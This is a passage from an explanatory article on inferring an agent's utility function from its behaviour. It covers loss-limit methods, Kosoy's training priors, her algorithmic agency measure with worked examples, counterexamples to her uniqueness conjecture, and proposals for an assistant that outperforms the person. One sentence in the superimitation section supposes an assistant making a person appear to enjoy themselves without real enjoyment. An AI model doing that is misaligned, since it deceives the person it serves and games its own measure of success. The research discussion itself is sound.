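|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
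| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows only one portal, most of them walk past any given portal. The maximum-entropy method fits the combined data, so these common mistakes influence the reward it infers. The limits allow each demonstrator some mistakes, so a reward can fit all the demonstrators without making their usual behaviour optimal.

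In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers using these demonstrations. With their method, the model scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

The method can still fail when the demonstrators' mistakes balance out. Suppose two drivers each pass the same two junctions, and turning left is better by the same amount at both. One driver turns left only at the first junction, and the other only at the second. If turning right were better by that amount instead, each driver would lose exactly as much as before, so no limits on their losses could show which way is better.

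A constant reward always fits, so Kim and colleagues choose the fitting reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. The observer supplies both this assumption and the limits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results.

### What a trainer has to assume about people

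Kosoy's training scheme needs the same kind of assumption. A trainer samples a utility function, simulates a teacher who pursues it, and chooses how the simulated teacher makes mistakes. The prior over agents therefore supplies the missing information.

In the earlier example, drivers took the road they preferred on 80% of trips, and the hill road was worth 0.85 to everyone. After three motorway trips, the motorway was the best response, with an expected utility of 0.985. Suppose the trainer also samples some contrary drivers, who take the road they like *less* on 80% of trips. If they make up 10% of drivers, the motorway's expected utility after the same three trips falls to 0.89, but it is still the best response. If they make up 20%, the motorway's expected utility falls to 0.79, and the assistant should choose the hill road.

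After 1,000 trips, mostly on the motorway, the assistant can be almost certain that the driver either prefers the motorway or is a contrary driver who prefers the coast, but watching more trips won't show which. With 20% contrary drivers, the motorway's expected utility is 0.8, and the hill road remains the best response.

The trainer can simulate contrary drivers as easily as ordinary ones, so the total utility function is sequentially generatable with either prior. The training scores again depend on the prior the trainer chose, so the trainer can't use them to detect that the prior is wrong. To estimate the share of contrary drivers among real people, the trainer would need to know some drivers' preferences from evidence other than their choice of road, and would have to decide what counts as such evidence.

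## Using program length to pick out an agent's utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann added the lengths of a planner and a reward, and found that some useless pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. Kosoy instead subtracts one length from another. In her view, a utility function explains a policy well if the function is short but every policy that achieves as much utility is long. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* turns this into a score, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM), and proposes that an observer infer the utility function with the highest score. This is one way to make precise Kosoy's 2016 idea of finding the utility function that makes it most reasonable to describe a person as an agent pursuing it.

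### Scoring an explanation

The score of a policy π is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that satisfy E_M,π′[U] ≥ E_M,π[U]. The symbols have these meanings:

- U is a computable utility function that gives a number between 0 and 1 to every infinite history of actions and observations.
- M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. It determines the agent's initial beliefs, called a Solomonoff prior, which give more weight to environments with shorter programs in that language.
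- E_M,π[U] is the expected utility of following π, according to those beliefs.
- K is description length in a fixed reference language, so K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the utility function and the language behind the beliefs.
- "sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M reaches or approaches.

Suppose a program plays a board game well, and its policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. Here are four explanations of its play, with invented lengths in bits:

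| Utility function | Length of utility and beliefs | Shortest policy that does at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for following this policy exactly, otherwise 0 | 10,050 | 10,000 | −50 |
| The same for every outcome | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| 1 for losing | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |
| 1 for winning | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

A utility function that rewards only this policy has to contain the policy, so it is about as long as the policy, and its score can't be much above zero however complicated the policy is. If every outcome has the same utility, a very short policy does as well as any other. If the goal is to lose, always playing the first legal move does at least as well as the program, which is very bad at losing. Winning is the only goal in the table that is both short to describe and hard to achieve as well as the program does.

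An observer can't make a bad explanation acceptable by attributing strange beliefs to the agent. An agent that believes any departure from π leads to disaster would follow π for almost any goal. But a description of this belief has to include π, and the length of that description counts towards K(U, M).

Since π always does as well as itself, g(π) can't be much above K(π). Kosoy suggests thinking of g(π) as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. For the game program, that is at least 8,000 of the 10,000 bits. A very simple policy can't score highly under any explanation. If the dog's policy of going to the kitchen and staying there takes 30 bits to describe, no explanation scores much above 30, so the measure gives little reason to think that the dog likes the kitchen. Kosoy similarly says that rocks have no canonical utility function.

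Policies with long descriptions can also score low. A policy that responds to each situation with a randomly chosen move may take many bits to describe, but probably no short utility function makes it hard to match. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies score, on average, at most about the description length of the process that generates them.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes an earlier intelligence measure to Legg and Hutter. It is essentially a policy's expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. This measure assumes that the reward is known, and its results can depend heavily on the programming language used to define the prior. In some languages, the highest-rated policy repeats one action forever because the prior makes every other action likely to lead to an inescapable state with very low reward. Kosoy's measure searches over languages as well as utility functions,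 so changing the reference language changes g by at most a constant.

### Counting the cost of search

Program length alone couldn't produce the 9,000 bits in the table. The game has finitely many positions, so a program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. If the rules take 1,000 bits and the search instructions take another 200, the goal of winning scores only 200 bits as an explanation of the program's play.

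For this reason, Kosoy at first thought that program length would be useless without a limit on computation. She then noticed that although a Solomonoff prior consists of computable environments, the prior is uncomputable, so a search program can't always find the best policy for it. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that starts from such a prior and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. AIXI is generally uncomputable, and if no program can match it, its score is infinite.

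But computable agents that plan by brute force can still get low scores. One commenter considered a program that approximates AIXI with a time limit of A(k, k), where A is the fast-growing Ackermann function. When k is 4, the limit has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, but specifying k takes only a few bits. If the search instructions take 1,000 bits, this program scores only slightly more than 1,000 on its own goal, although it can search far more thoroughly than any physical computer. Kosoy agreed that this was an important problem and said she expected the version without computational limits to be only a toy model.

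A more realistic version would also count the computation used. In an earlier sketch, Kosoy added up description length, the logarithms of running time and preparation time, and the memory used for each, with a weight for each resource. If each doubling of time adds one bit to the total, searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much as storing an n-bit answer.

Suppose Gilboa's gadget shopper chooses from catalogues of 1,000 products and always finds an affordable bundle with every required feature if one exists. Let the utility function take 200 bits to describe and 2¹³ steps to evaluate. An exhaustive search needs 100 more bits of program and checks up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bundles. If we ignore memory and preparation, and assume that no cheaper policy does as well, the costs are:

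| Resources counted | Utility function | Exhaustive search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Program length and running time | 213 | 1,313 | 1,100 |

The second score is high because finding a good bundle takes far more computation than checking one. If someone found an equally short program that checked only 2^√n bundles from n products, the score would fall from 1,100 to about 130.

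This approach selects a very different utility function from the one Echenique, Golovin and Wierman construct. Their function is easy to maximise but contains a list of the shopper's past purchases. The policy that maximises it needs little more than the same list, so the function scores about zero. Kosoy's measure gives its highest scores to functions that are easy to describe and evaluate but hard to maximise.

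This method can therefore infer a utility function that is intractable to maximise, although the function may still be sequentially generatable, as the gadget shopper's can be. Anyone who has enough computing power to run the observed policy can do as well as the observed agent, but doing better may be infeasible.

### Is the inferred function unique?

To simplify inference, Kosoy first assumes that the observer knows the agent's prior. The score becomes

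g₀(π) = sup over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

with the same condition on π′, and the observer looks for a U that achieves the highest score or comes close to it.

There may be several such functions. Changing the reference language for K can shift the scores by a bounded amount, so a function that scored 8,000 may then score lower than one that scored 7,990. Kosoy expects the inferred function to be reasonably stable only when the policy's score is very high.

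If the prior is also unknown, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same decisions. A driver who avoids the coast road might think it has a 10% chance of a landslide that would lower their utility by 20 units, or a 20% chance of one that would lower it by 10. The expected loss is 2 units either way. Kosoy therefore suggests recovering only the product of probability and utility. The product would not be enough for an assistant that knows the real risk of a landslide, because the assistant would also need to know how much the driver dislikes landslides.

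Kosoy then considers an agent that has an infinite score and is AIXI for some computable utility function. Small changes to a few rewards might not affect its policy, so the function may not be completely unique. But she conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for both U₁ and U₂, then for each infinite history x there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β

for every history y that agrees with x for long enough. The two functions might differ in how they value early events, but for histories with a sufficiently long common beginning, they would have to agree apart from scale and a constant.

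The conjecture is false in this form. Suppose an agent never opens a certain door. Let U₂ equal U₁, except that U₂ is 0 for every history in which the agent opens the door. This only makes opening the door less attractive, so the agent's policy is optimal for both functions. But if U₁ assigns different values to histories in which the agent opens the door, no choice of α and β can make the two functions agree on those histories, because U₂ is constant there.

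Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Require the utility function to depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Allow only "instrumental" rewards, which depend on how the environment would respond to the agent's future actions.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

The third repair might be too weak for an assistant that tries to improve on the agent, because the best plan could involve opening the door. Kosoy didn't know how to extend the fourth repair to agents with finite scores.

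The first repair isn't enough on its own. Suppose an agent sees a green or red light at the start and after each action, and let k be the number of green lights before the first red one. Define U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, with both equal to 1 if the light is always green. A commenter constructed a prior that assigns probability ¾ to a world where the light starts green, the first action always produces green and the second always produces red. Always taking the first action is then optimal for both functions. But near the history in which every light is green, the functions can agree only if α = (3/2)ᵏ, which no single α satisfies for every k.

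The agent in this example follows a very simple policy, so its score is low. The commenter suspected that the problem also arises for agents with infinite scores but didn't find an example. The conjecture might therefore still hold for those agents if their utility depends only on observations.

An assistant may not need the exact utility function. Kosoy had earlier conjectured that if two explanations both give a policy a high enough score, the best policy for one is also nearly the best for the other. If so, the assistant could use either explanation. She later thought her formal statement of this conjecture was also false, but that a different version might work.

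### Mistakes and preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to Kosoy's rule, because the rule doesn't search for the shortest explanation overall. Their indifferent planner can be paired with a constant reward, and their greedy planner is paired with a reward for following the observed policy. Both rewards score about zero or less. Kosoy's formula also excludes planners that minimise reward, since it evaluates a policy only by the utility the policy achieves.

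However, this exclusion assumes that agents aren't contrary. Kosoy's rule therefore depends on something like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, although it doesn't require a list of human biases. The rule selects the goal that best explains an agent's abilities, which matches what the agent wants only if the agent uses those abilities to get what it wants.

The rule can also confuse a small mistake with a preference. Suppose the game program never moves its king early, even when doing so would help it win. An observer could explain this by adding 40 bits to the utility function, so that a win counts only if the king stays put early on. If the shortest other policy that wins just as often under this restriction takes 9,050 bits instead of 9,000, the score rises from 8,000 to 8,010. This difference is too small to show whether keeping the king in place is a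 preference or a mistake.

Kosoy doesn't think irrational behaviour shows that people lack utility functions. She points out that people change their irrational habits once they learn about them, unless a habit is too minor to be worth the effort. She attributes irrational behaviour to limited information or computing power, to noise, or to errors that disappear under more ideal conditions. She also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned with someone's values makes sense only in a model where that person has reasonably well-defined values. She compares such values to the Sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astrophysics although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

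How people respond when they learn about a habit could help an observer judge whether the habit is a mistake. If the game program started moving its king early after seeing statistics on the games it had lost, its old habit would look more like a mistake. A complete policy includes this response, even if the program never sees the statistics. But Kosoy acknowledges that watching a person doesn't show what they would do in situations that never arise. It is also unclear whether muscle movements, brain activity, or an inner monologue should count as the person's actions.

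Other researchers have designed measures that allow for specific kinds of mistakes by the agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how far an observer can regard a system as pursuing a goal, given either a known utility function or a class of candidates. They adapt the maximum-entropy model of a noisy agent and provide algorithms for computing their measure in Markov decision processes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* identifies a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues as the most closely related work. That method gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that the agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

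### Doing better than the observed agent

Kosoy wants to use the inferred utility function to build an assistant that pursues a person's goals much more effectively than the person does, which she calls superimitation. She notes that most research on inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match the observed agent or to remove noise from its behaviour.

However, she expects exact inference only in the limit of infinitely high scores, where the observed agent is already optimal and cannot be improved on. An agent with a finite score may leave room for improvement, but errors in the inferred function could cancel the benefit. Suppose a person achieves 90% of the utility available to them. An assistant with the same options can gain at most 10 percentage points over a perfect copy of the person. If errors in the inferred function reduce the assistant's utility by 15 points, it will do worse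 than the copy.

One solution is to give the assistant more actions or observations than the person has. In one version, the assistant and the person act in parallel, and the assistant observes everything the person sees and does. The utility functions in this theory depend on observations, so the assistant might make the person appear to enjoy themselves without their actually enjoying themselves. Kosoy also finds this solution disappointing because she wants the assistant to think better, not just to have better sensors and controls.

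She prefers to give the assistant a faster computer, or one that can run programs the person can't. The assistant could then have the same goals and information as a human chess player but analyse each position more deeply. She expects a mathematical treatment would let both agents approach the same ideal, with the assistant approaching it faster. This is still a proposal for a model, and no theorem shows that the assistant would do better than the person.

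### Replacing description length

No program can compute description length in general. To show that 9,000 bits is the minimum in the game example, an observer would have to rule out every shorter program, including programs that run for a very long time and may never stop.

The expected utilities also need a more precise definition. Kosoy's utility functions apply to infinite histories, but a Solomonoff prior includes programs that stop producing observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) encounter this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. The probability that observations stop can be interpreted as the agent's chance of death.

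The utility assigned to an interrupted history can change which policy is best. Suppose one action guarantees a utility of 0.6. Another gives 0.9 if the observations continue, but there is a 40% chance that they stop. If an interrupted history has utility 0, the second action has an expected utility of 0.54, so the first is better. If an interrupted history has utility 1, the second action is better because its expected utility is 0.94.

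To make the theory practical, Kosoy wants to replace the Solomonoff prior and its associated complexity measure. The new prior should still favour simple descriptions and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the world. Each of its hypotheses should also have a nearly optimal policy that can be found in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis.

No known prior meets all these requirements. Efficient algorithms exist for Markov decision processes with few states or with linear structure, but these models are too limited for the real world and usually don't favour simple hypotheses. The algorithms also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. If some mistakes are irreversible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when the agent considers only a few deterministic hypotheses.

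Making every objective easy to maximise would also undermine the agency measure. If one short, fast program could find the best policy for any allowed utility function and beliefs, that program plus a description of an agent's utility function and beliefs would match the agent. No explanation could then score much higher than the program's length. Kosoy's requirements don't necessarily have this effect, because finding the best policy can be easy for each hypothesis and still hard for an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

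In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the search for a suitable prior was still very much open, and that some preliminary results would appear in a paper on "ambiguous online learning". She has since published this work, which concerns learners that can give several possible answers at once. Her undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists her research group's main areas as learning from compositional structure, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between agents. The agency measure is not among them, and her review mentions no new theorem about it.
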